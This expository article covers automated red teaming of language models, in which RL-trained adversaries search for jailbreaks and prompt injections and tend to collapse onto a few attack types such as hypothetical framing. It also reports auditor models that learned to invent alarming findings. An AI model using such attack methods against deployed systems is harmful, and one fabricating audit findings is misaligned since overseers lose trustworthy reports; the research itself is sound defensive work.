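# Exploration incentives in adversarial search for failures of learned models

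## Searching automatically for a model's failures

Developers usually cannot tell in advance which inputs will make a trained model fail. Adversarial search uses a program to look for those inputs. For language models it is often called automated red teaming, after the older practice in which people play the attacker. The model under test is the *target*. The program that produces the inputs is the *adversary*, and it is often a language model itself. Each input it tries is an *attack*, which can be one question, a whole conversation or, when the target steers a simulated car, a sequence of disturbances on the road. A *judge* (a classifier, another model or a fixed rule) then decides whether the target failed.

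Many adversaries learn from a reward, and the simplest is a *success-only reward*, which counts only the failures found. This reward is easy to compute, and adversaries trained on it find many failures. But it gives them no reason to look for a different failure once they have one that works, and in practice trained adversaries tend to settle on a few similar attacks. Researchers call this *convergence*, or mode collapse. Exploration incentives are changes to the reward, or to the way the search picks its attacks, that aim to keep the adversary looking for different failures.

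### Once round the loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out the loop that later work has mostly kept. The adversary generates a question, the target answers it, and the judge uses both to estimate the probability that the answer is offensive. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was also the adversary, and the judge was a much smaller Gopher fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies.

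The loop works without any learning. The adversary wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Learning adds an update step, which uses the judge's verdicts to change the adversary so that its next batch succeeds more often. Perez and colleagues tried several update methods, and reinforcement learning raised the *attack success rate* (ASR, the share of attacks that the judge counts as failures) the most, to over 40%. The adversary became more than ten times as successful largely by writing variations on a single idea, since 78% of the questions in that batch contained the same word.

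The 2026 versions of the loop differ mainly in their parts. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the adversary, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini as the target and a public classifier as the judge. The adversary wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests (the *goals*), so each update used 1,536 attacks and a run of 24 updates used 36,864. After every second update of the adversary, Tava trained the target to refuse attacks that had just worked, a process called *co-training*. Even so, the median success rate rose from about 4% in the first few updates to about 40% in the last few. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also alternated between training the adversary and training the target. Their judge, GPT-4.1, gives a score between 0 and 1 rather than a verdict, and their attacks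 run over several turns, so the adversary can react to each reply.

These methods depend on the accuracy of the judge. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier produces false alarms and, worse, can miss whole classes of failure. Training the adversary makes the problem worse, because it rewards the adversary for whatever the judge accepts, including what the judge accepts by mistake. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in auditors, models that question a target over many turns and report on hidden behaviours. Under two simple rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target worked better, though the researchers also had to mix in harmless targets to keep false positives rare.

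### Policies, rewards and updates

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the adversary is a *policy*, written $\pi$: a probability distribution from which it draws its attacks. A policy-gradient update moves the model's parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $x$ is an attack and $A(x)$ is a score computed from its reward. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(x)$ points towards parameters that make $x$ more probable. An attack with a positive score therefore becomes more likely, an attack with a negative score less likely, and the size of the score sets the size of the push. Note that an attack which the policy did not draw contributes nothing to the update, however well it would have worked.

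What should the updates maximise? Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, wrote the objective of Perez and colleagues as one formula:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

Here $y$ is the target's reply and $R(y)$ measures how unwanted it is. The second term is the *KL penalty*, scaled by the weight $\beta$, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the language model from which the adversary started. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\left(\pi(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right)$ over attacks drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on attacks that the reference model would rarely write.

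Perez and colleagues added the penalty to stop the adversary from collapsing onto a single high-reward question, while Hong and colleagues describe it as a way to keep the attacks close to natural language. The penalty does help with variety. At the highest weight that Perez and colleagues tried, the questions were about as varied, and about as hard for the target, as questions written by paid human adversaries. The 40% figure came from the lowest weight. However, the penalty only measures distance from a fixed starting point and doesn't account for what the adversary has already tried, so repeating an attack doesn't increase the penalty.

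The 2026 studies above compute the score $A$ by *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. The adversary writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each attack's score is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

For example, suppose a group of 16 attacks has reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 4 succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, it scores +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the adversary learns nothing from that goal. This happens often early in training. In Tava's runs, only 39% of the groups provided any learning signal at first, compared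 with 89% by the end.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this score depends entirely on how an output's value compares with that of other outputs for the same prompt. It adds that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers, or nearly none, are right. With a success-only reward, two successful attacks in one group receive the same score, even if one nearly copies earlier attacks and the other is entirely new. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads, identifies this equal scoring as a likely reason why its baseline adversary stopped finding new strategies. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, likewise traced convergence to the success-only reward acting through the group-relative score.

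### A number for resemblance

To say that two attacks are alike, a program needs a way to compare texts. The usual tool is an *embedding*: a model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then serves as a measure of similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

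The vectors $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$ have dot product $3\cdot4+4\cdot3=24$, and both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is $24/25=0.96$. They point almost the same way. If $v$ is $(4,-3)$ instead, the dot product and the similarity are both zero. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. *Cosine distance* is one minus the similarity, and the average distance between pairs of attacks is a common measure of how varied a batch is.

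*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) measured embedding similarities between attack prompts for 50 harmful requests. With one of its embedding models, two prompts that shared both the request and the strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.35. Similarity therefore depended mostly on the request and hardly on the strategy, so a batch that spans many topics can look varied on this measure even if every attack uses the same trick. Tava avoids part of this problem by comparing only attacks that the adversary wrote for the same goal.

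### Two uses for the failures

Developers run these searches to assess how a model fails and to collect examples for retraining it. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives both as reasons to automate the work. Both purposes require finding many kinds of failure.

Using an attack success rate as an estimate is a problem because the rate depends on the adversary's distribution of attacks as well as on the target. Song and colleagues point out that a collapsed adversary biases the evaluation towards repeatedly testing near-duplicates. Its success rate, whether high or low, provides almost no information about weaknesses the adversary never probed.

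When a target model is retrained on the attacks found against it, an adversary stuck on similar attacks gives it a narrower range of failures to learn from, as Tava notes. Bullwinkel and colleagues worry that this limits robustness against attacks from outside the training distribution. *DiveR-CT* (2024) provides some direct evidence that variety helps. In its experiments, safety tuning on more diverse attacks produced safer models.

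Large developers now use the same adversary to find failures and to train models against them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model rewarded for eliciting valid failures, while a collection of targets in training are rewarded for resisting and finishing their original tasks. In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (attempts to override the model's instructions). Because GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, the more informative comparison is probably OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier.

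OpenAI's account also proposes that the adversary explores because it has to find stronger and more diverse attacks as the targets become more robust. This is plausible, since an attack that stops working no longer earns reward. But this pressure is not enough in general, since Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their adversary's attacks narrow despite co-training.

### Exploring and exploiting: four families of attack

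A toy example illustrates the conflict. Suppose every possible attack on a target belongs to one of four families, each of which exposes a different kind of failure. Each attack succeeds independently, with a probability that depends only on its family: 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.05 for D. The adversary has a budget of 100 attacks and knows none of these probabilities at the start.

To *exploit* is to draw from the family that has worked best so far. To *explore* is to spend attacks on the others. One hundred attacks from A give about 60 successes and reveal one kind of failure. Here is how that compares with two other ways to spend the budget:

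| Attacks from A, B, C, D | Expected successes | Expected kinds of failure found | Chance of finding D's failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 60 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 55 | 3.0 | 23% |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 36 | 3.7 | 72% |

Moving just 15 attacks away from A loses about five successes and triples the expected number of kinds found. Moving further from A loses more successes, mainly because a success from D takes 20 attempts on average. An adversary can also explore too much. If it drew only from D, it would be searching an unusual area but would succeed only about five times. OpenAI described both errors in 2024, reporting that automated adversaries often either repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work.

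In most of reinforcement learning, a learner explores only to find the alternative that gives the highest reward. Once it is reasonably sure which one that is, trying the others is a waste. Likewise, under a success-only reward, B, C and D are worth trying only until A is clearly ahead. A tester has a further reason to try them, because the search is also meant to find new kinds of failure.

The standard success measures do not measure this difference. Researchers often report ASR@k, the share of test goals for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the four probabilities hold for every goal, an adversary that draws only from A has an expected ASR@8 of $1-0.4^8$, or 99.9%.

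A moderate KL penalty doesn't change the ranking either. If the reference model draws from the four families equally, and we count only the choice of family, a policy that always picks A has a divergence of $\log 4\approx1.39$. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.14, which reduces that policy's average reward from 0.60 to 0.46. The even spread has no penalty and averages 0.36, so it beats pure A only if $\beta$ exceeds about 0.17.

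Suppose the developers retrain the target on the 60 successful attacks from A, and this fixes every failure in A but none in the other families. This is a pessimistic assumption, since real repairs may well carry over to related attacks. If the developers test again with the same adversary, still drawing only from A, they will measure an attack success rate of zero, even though the target still fails on half of all attacks from B.

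## Why an adversary rewarded only for success repeats itself

An adversary that draws all its attacks from family A is a poor tester, but under a success-only reward it is the best policy there is. Write $p_k$ for the share of attacks that a policy draws from family $k$, and $q_k$ for that family's probability of success. The policy's average reward is

$$J(p)=\sum_k p_k\,q_k.$$

This is a weighted average of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, so it can't exceed 0.6, and it reaches 0.6 only if $p_A=1$. Each attack that the adversary moves from A to B lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1, and nothing in the reward makes up for the loss. The same argument applies within a family. If some versions of A work better than others, the optimum uses only the best version. Even if A and B both succeeded 60% of the time, the reward wouldn't favor variety, because using only A would earn the same expected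 reward as an even mixture of the two.

A KL penalty does change the optimum. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*_k=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},k}\,e^{q_k/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference model draws from the four families equally and $\beta=0.1$, A gets 70% of the attacks, B 26%, C 3.5% and D 0.3%. With $\beta=0.005$, the weight in Tava's experiments, B gets about two attacks for every billion from A. This comparison is rough, since it counts only the choice of family. But GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is never more than 0.5 for a reward of 0 or 1, and that makes the penalty weaker still.

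*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this formula and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option keeps some probability. That is technically true, but an attack with a probability of two in a billion would not appear in any realistic number of attempts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reaches the more useful conclusion that, with a weak penalty, the target distribution of training is itself concentrated.

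### How the updates get there

The optimum describes where training would end up if it ran for long enough. To see how GRPO moves a policy in that direction, suppose the adversary assigns each family a number $z_k$, its *logit*, and draws family $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{z_k}$. (A language model chooses each token in this way.) If the groups are large, one update changes each logit on average by

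$$\Delta z_k=\eta\,p_k\,\frac{q_k-\bar q}{\sigma},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar q$ is the current success rate over all families, and $\sigma=\sqrt{\bar q(1-\bar q)}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The fraction is the average score of an attack from family $k$. The factor $p_k$ is there because the update learns only from attacks that the adversary actually drew.

Here is what happens if the adversary starts with an even spread and takes steps of size 2:

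| Updates | A | B | C | D | Success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 2 | 38% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 44% |
| 5 | 58% | 25% | 11% | 6% | 51% |
| 10 | 80% | 13% | 4% | 2% | 56% |

A different step size would change how many updates this takes. B's attacks initially succeed more often than the average of 36%, so B's share grows. After five updates the average has passed 50%, and B's attacks then earn negative scores on average, although they succeed as often as before. GRPO scores each attack relative to the adversary's current attacks, so as A's share grows, the success rate an attack needs to avoid a penalty rises toward A's.

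Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the factor $p_k$ is a cause of collapse. Suppose that B also succeeded 60% of the time, but the adversary started out writing A twice as often. Attacks from A and B would get the same average score, but A's logit would rise twice as fast, so the adversary would favor A more and more. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. The policy trained with GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping the policy random.

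They call this collapse inevitable, which seems a little too strong. If every family succeeded equally often, every average score would be zero and their equation would give no drift. A large enough KL penalty would also keep the optimum spread out. However, an adversary with a weak penalty and attacks of very uneven quality is unlikely to meet either condition.

### Three runs that narrowed

A real adversary writes attacks one token at a time instead of choosing from four families, and an update that makes one successful attack more likely also changes the probability of many others. The toy calculation therefore doesn't show how much variety a trained adversary loses, or how quickly. Tava measured this loss in two November 2026 studies.

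The first study used the co-training loop described earlier, with the Qwen adversary, the Phi-4-mini target and a success-only reward. The adversary's instructions included no strategies or examples, so it was free to use any strategy. After every update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals outside its training set. Tava scored these test attacks against the original, untrained target so changes in the target wouldn't affect the comparison.

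To measure variety, Tava defined *attack diversity retention*. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average cosine distance between pairs of attacks that the adversary writes for goal $b$ after $u$ updates. Retention is the total of these distances relative to the untrained adversary:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacks for a goal are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. In one run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60.

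After 24 updates, retention had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs' final checks, while success had risen. At the last checkpoint, the first attack on a test goal succeeded 73%, 58% and 81% of the time, compared with at most 4% before training. ASR@8 rose from around 20% to 100% in every run, so by the end it no longer showed any difference between the adversaries.

Diversity rose before it declined in two of the three runs. In one, retention reached 1.41 after a single update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In the other, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Retention hardly rose in the third run. A researcher who stopped the first two runs early could therefore have concluded that a success-only reward makes attacks more varied.

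Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven broad families by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. Requests for the content in another format fell from 53% of successes over the first three updates to 16% over the last three, while requests framed as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% to 63%. Not every run settled on one family, however. Hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes at the end of the first run but only 32% at the end of the third, where three other families had substantial shares. Retention was almost the same in both, so an adversary can keep several kinds of attack and still lose variety by writing each kind more uniformly. Most of the attacks still weren't near-copies, although the share of pairs for one goal with a similarity above 0.95 rose from under 5% to between 13% and 21%.

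Part of the decline comes from length. Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, even among the untrained adversary's attacks, and in two runs the average attack roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, final retention was higher, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. That is still a clear loss, but the uncertainty intervals extended above 0.75, the threshold Tava had set in advance for calling an adversary less diverse. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that retention had fallen below this threshold, which could make the result look somewhat more certain than it is.

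### Six candidate causes

All three runs used the same training method, so the first study couldn't explain the narrowing. In the second, Tava considered six possible causes:

1. The target learns to refuse earlier attacks, which leaves the adversary with fewer that work.
2. Some attacks succeed more often than others regardless of training, and the adversary follows them.
3. The reward makes successful attacks more likely, so the next batch contains more of them, and the cycle compounds.
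4. Each update trains on at most 512 of the attacks in a batch, and this sample might be skewed.
5. A few very large updates push the adversary into a narrow region.
6. The measure falls for some other reason, such as length, while the variety of strategies stays the same.

Tava then trained three adversaries from the same random seed. One repeated the earlier co-training, one attacked a frozen target, and one repeated the co-training with the adversary's learning rate halved.

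| | Co-training | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Test attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Test attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The adversary facing a frozen target narrowed sooner than under co-training and ended up in about the same place. It should have narrowed less if the target's learning were the main cause. The difference at update 12 is probably more than chance, since the four co-training runs at the full learning rate across both studies had retention between 0.70 and 0.89 at that point. But the timing is uncertain, because retention in the first two arms already differed by 0.16 by the second update, while their settings were still identical.

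OpenAI proposed that an adversary keeps exploring because its targets improve. In Tava's runs, an improving target delayed the adversary's narrowing by about six updates but did not prevent it. However, each round of target training lasted only about 12 optimizer steps, and a target that learned faster might have forced the adversary to change more.

Much of the advantage that the halved learning rate shows in the table at update 12 comes from slower learning. Tava therefore also compared the adversaries at checkpoints where they were about equally successful. When between 50% and 60% of test attacks succeeded, the slower adversary kept less variety than the one with ordinary co-training. Average retention was 0.87 with co-training, 0.71 with the halved learning rate and 0.64 with the frozen target.

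The sampling of training attacks didn't cause the narrowing, since the sampled attacks were as diverse as the full batch and contained almost the same mix of families. Very large updates can't be the main cause either, because the half-rate run had no large updates and still lost 30% of its spread. The frozen-target run had one update in which the KL divergence from the base model reached 2,562, compared with less than 3 for almost all the others. Tava leaves open whether large early updates sped up the narrowing at the beginning.

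Length again accounted for part of the decline. Corrected for length, retention at update 24 was 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen target and 0.84 with the half learning rate. The correction removed about half of the loss in the half-rate run. A separate measure based on shared three-word sequences showed no comparable decline, but attacks for the same goal shared so few of these at the start that the measure could hardly have detected one. The result therefore depends on one embedding model.

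### What the successful attacks had in common

The remaining possible explanations for the repetition are that some attacks have a lasting advantage and that the reward amplifies it. Tava's evidence for both comes from the training attacks.

First, successful attacks were more alike than the batch they came from. Tava compared the average distance between successful attacks with the average distance between all valid attacks for the same goals, and the first was smaller in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. In the three new runs, the ratio of the first distance to the second stayed between 0.70 and 0.93 from the first update. So at every update, the reward favoured a narrower set of attacks than the adversary was currently writing. The 72 comparisons come from only three adversaries, each changing gradually, so they are much weaker evidence than 72 independent comparisons would be.

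Attacks that resembled an earlier success were also more likely to succeed. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous batch. If that attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This advantage persisted even after the target had trained on earlier successes. In the co-training run, the data rule out a fall of more than about 3 points over the first 12 updates.

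Convergence was clearest in how attacks began. In the co-training run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks between updates 7 and 11, and in 83% to 88% in the last four updates. The opening also spread across goals, and the average distance between attacks on different goals fell from 0.232 to 0.136.

The alternatives that disappeared were not much worse. Late in the co-training run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%, close to the gap between A and B in the toy example. The scores followed the same pattern. Between updates 9 and 14, attacks with the common opening had positive average scores. From update 17, their average was near zero because they made up most of each group and so largely set its mean. The other attacks averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 over the next few updates, even though about half of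 them worked.

A few lucky attacks do not seem to steer the whole run, even though GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes. In the earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied between 45% and 66% of all positive score over the first three updates, but less than 8% over the last three. Diversity kept falling between those two periods.

All of this fits the convergence argument but doesn't establish that the reward is the cause. Tava did not measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. Some evidence also contradicts a simple version of the argument. In the earlier runs, a family overrepresented among successes in one batch was hardly more likely than other families to grow in the next (the correlations were 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). In the new runs, the correlations were higher, between 0.30 and 0.65.

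It is also unclear why the common pattern succeeds more often. The target may be weak against it, or the judge may accept it too easily, and Tava had neither a second judge nor a human check. The adversary may also get better at a pattern by writing it thousands of times. The most important gap is that none of the three arms changed the reward, and each arm had only one seed. A direct test would add a reward for novelty and change nothing else. If the attacks then stayed diverse at the same success rate, there would be much stronger evidence that the success-only reward causes the repetition.

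### The loss of entropy

Researchers who train language models on mathematics and programming see a similar decline, and they usually describe it in terms of *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a policy is:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k.$$

An even spread over four families has an entropy of $\log 4\approx1.39$, and a policy that always picks A has an entropy of zero. In the toy example, entropy falls to 0.66 after ten updates.

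Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models and found that entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept falling towards zero. In runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. They also derived an approximation for how one policy-gradient update changes entropy:

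$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{k\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi_k,\ \pi_k A_k\right),$$

where $A_k$ is the score of option $k$. Entropy falls if the options with high scores are already the probable ones, and it rises if they are rare. In their experiments the covariance stayed positive throughout training, since the models tended to be right when they were confident, and so entropy kept falling.

This might also explain the early rise in Tava's runs. Suppose an adversary starts with 90% of its attacks in D and 10% in A. Because A is rare and has a high score, the first updates increase entropy, which peaks when A and D each have half of the attacks and falls as A takes over. In Tava's first study, hypothetical framing made up only 7% or 8% of attacks during the first three updates. Its share of successes was at least double that in the two runs where diversity rose, but only slightly higher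 than its share of attacks in the third. With three runs this could easily be a coincidence, and Tava mentions the entropy account only as support for the general interpretation, without testing it.

Cui and colleagues also fitted performance $R$ as a function of entropy $H$, $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$. If the fit holds, a model improves by losing entropy and stops improving once it has none left. They noted that studies with other models or training data had observed different patterns, and later work has weakened the claim. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy near its starting value. The model's score on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of the model trained without the bonus. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025)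 also argues that Cui and colleagues' method of estimating changes in entropy wrongly treats different states as equivalent.

Jin and colleagues found other influences on entropy that Tava's experiments did not vary. One is *clipping*, which stops an update from further reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. A 20% increase is tiny for a rare token, so clipping limits how much each update can reinforce unusual choices that worked. Raising the limit to 28% prevented entropy collapse in their experiments. Less diverse training data made the collapse worse, and reusing each batch for more updates sped it up. Tava's adversaries used the 20% limit, trained on the same 96 goals throughout, and took up to 64 optimizer steps on each batch. These settings might therefore have caused some of the narrowing, in which case adversaries trained with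 the same reward but different settings would narrow more slowly.

Cui and colleagues proposed remedies that restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. One, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to those tokens alone. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software, KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports mixed results. KL-Cov had the best average accuracy of the methods compared at 7 billion parameters, but a run with the other remedy, Clip-Cov, broke down late in training, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. A model trained with another method still answered 71% of that benchmark's problems correctly, although its entropy had fallen almost to zero early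 in training.

Low entropy may do little harm to a model that solves mathematics problems, as long as its answers are right. An adversary needs variety, but keeping entropy high probably wouldn't be enough to preserve that variety. These studies measure entropy token by token, so an adversary could keep it high by wording the same trick in many different ways. When Bullwinkel and colleagues stabilized their adversary's token entropy with a recent method, its dominant strategy stayed the same.

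## Penalising resemblance to earlier attacks

One way to keep an adversary from settling on A is to pay it for being unpredictable. An entropy bonus adds the policy's entropy to its average reward, scaled by a weight $\lambda$:

$$J(p)=\sum_k p_k q_k-\lambda\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one family to another makes no difference to $J$. The derivative of $J$ with respect to $p_k$ is $q_k-\lambda(\log p_k+1)$, so this expression must have the same value for all four families. It follows that $\log p_k$ equals $q_k/\lambda$ plus a constant, or

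$$p_k=\frac{e^{q_k/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the exponentials for A, B, C and D are about 403, 148, 20 and 1.6. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 70%, 26%, 3.5% and 0.3%, the same as with the KL penalty of weight 0.1 earlier.

The two agree only because the reference model in that example drew from the four families equally. To see why, split the divergence into two parts:

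$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The last term, the *cross-entropy*, is the average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ over the policy's attacks. It is large when the adversary writes attacks that the reference model would rarely write. If the reference model gives all four attacks the same probability, the cross-entropy is always $\log 4$, so only the entropy matters.

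Real reference models do not spread probability evenly across outputs. *PISmith* (2026), which trains adversaries against defences to prompt injection, argues that the entropy part of the KL penalty helps the search, while the cross-entropy part ties the adversary to a general-purpose model that has no information about effective attacks. It therefore drops the KL penalty and keeps a pure entropy bonus. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an adaptive version, in which the bonus grows as the average reward falls and stops raising entropy once entropy is high enough. This suits an adversary that has found almost nothing yet. It probably does less against convergence, because the bonus shrinks as success rises, and Tava's adversaries narrowed their range of attacks while their success was rising.

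In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used shared code to reimplement five methods for training an adversary. They list the KL penalty as necessary, but one method scored about the same without it. Its score fell only when they also stopped using LoRA, which trains a small number of parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. LoRA may have kept the adversary from drifting too far, so this experiment doesn't show that the penalty was needed.

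### Counting earlier attempts

An entropy bonus has no memory. The hundredth attack from A earns just as much as the first, and an attack from D earns no more for being the first of its kind. A *count bonus* changes this by paying less for each repetition. Let $n_k$ be the number of attacks tried so far from family $k$, and suppose the adversary always picks the family with the largest value of

$$q_k+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_k}}.$$

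To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it knows the true success rates. Each pick lowers the value of the family picked, so the four values level out at some common number $c$, and $n_k\approx 1/(c-q_k)^2$. For a total of 100 attacks, $c$ is about 0.719. Here are the rounded solutions for this budget and two larger ones:

| Total attacks | A | B | C | D |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 71 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
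| 1,000 | 931 | 57 | 9 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 9,904 | 83 | 10 | 3 |

The first row looks much like the result of the entropy bonus, with a little more for C and D. But exploration then stops. A's value never falls below 0.6, so the adversary picks B only while B's bonus is above 0.1, which requires $n_B$ to be below 100. However long the search runs, it tries B about 100 times, C about 11 times and D three or four times. Its chance of ever seeing D's failure stays below 20%.

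With the entropy bonus, in contrast, D continues to receive 0.3% of attacks. That is less than one attack in the first 100 but about 29 in 10,000, which gives a 77% chance of finding D's failure. The count bonus therefore explores rare families sooner, but the entropy bonus overtakes it after roughly 1,000 attacks.

Count bonuses fade because they come from the problem of finding the best option, where the uncertainty about a success rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. After 100 tries, the adversary's estimate of B's success rate is accurate to within about five percentage points, so it has little reason to keep checking whether B beats A. Some algorithms put a logarithm in the bonus's numerator so that they never abandon an option completely, but even then the number of tries for B grows only with the logarithm of the total.

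Counting attacks is also hard with a language model, because it rarely writes exactly the same attack twice and isn't given a list of attack families to count instead. Methods for language models therefore replace the count with a measure of how much a new attack resembles earlier ones.

### Curiosity, term by term

The best-known of these methods is the curiosity-driven red teaming that Hong and colleagues published in 2024. They added two kinds of payment to the usual objective of success minus a KL penalty:

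$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

The success term $R(y)$ is the probability, according to a hate-speech classifier, that the target's reply is toxic. The KL penalty has a small weight, $\beta=0.001$. The next term, with weight 0.01, is an entropy bonus, because the average of $-\log\pi(x)$ over the policy's attacks is the policy's entropy. Each $B_i$ is a novelty reward computed by comparing the attack with every attack written since training began. Both novelty rewards have weight 1, the same as the success term.

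One novelty reward penalises shared wording. It is the negative of *SelfBLEU*, which measures the proportion of a text's short word sequences that also occur in earlier texts, combined over several sequence lengths. For example, "The red car stopped" contains three two-word sequences, two of which also occur in "the red car turned", and two three-word sequences, one of which occurs there. The other reward is the negative cosine similarity between the attack's embedding and those of earlier attacks, which is meant to catch attacks that say the same thing in other words. The paper's formula adds up these similarities, but the researchers also say that the reward stays on the same scale as success, which would require averaging them.

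Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty rewards fall with repetition, so the adversary has to move on to keep earning them.

The adversary was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, very small for 2024. Hong and colleagues tested it on two tasks, with three random seeds for each method. In text continuation, the adversary added a few words to the first four words of a film review, and a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews continued the text. In instruction following, it wrote requests for two models, GPT2-alpaca and the 7-billion-parameter Dolly-v2-7B. A penalty for gibberish kept these requests readable.

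In text continuation, the curious adversary drew toxic replies about as often as an adversary trained on success and the KL penalty alone, and its attacks were much more varied. In instruction following, it was also more successful. The researchers suggest that effective attacks were harder to find in this task, so better exploration increased the success rate.

They also compared it with a method by Casper and colleagues that rewards variety in the target's replies. With this method, the adversary's attacks stayed repetitive. In the published samples against Dolly, it generated nearly the same question repeatedly and got different answers. Because a single attack can draw many different replies, rewarding varied replies gives the adversary little incentive to vary its attacks.

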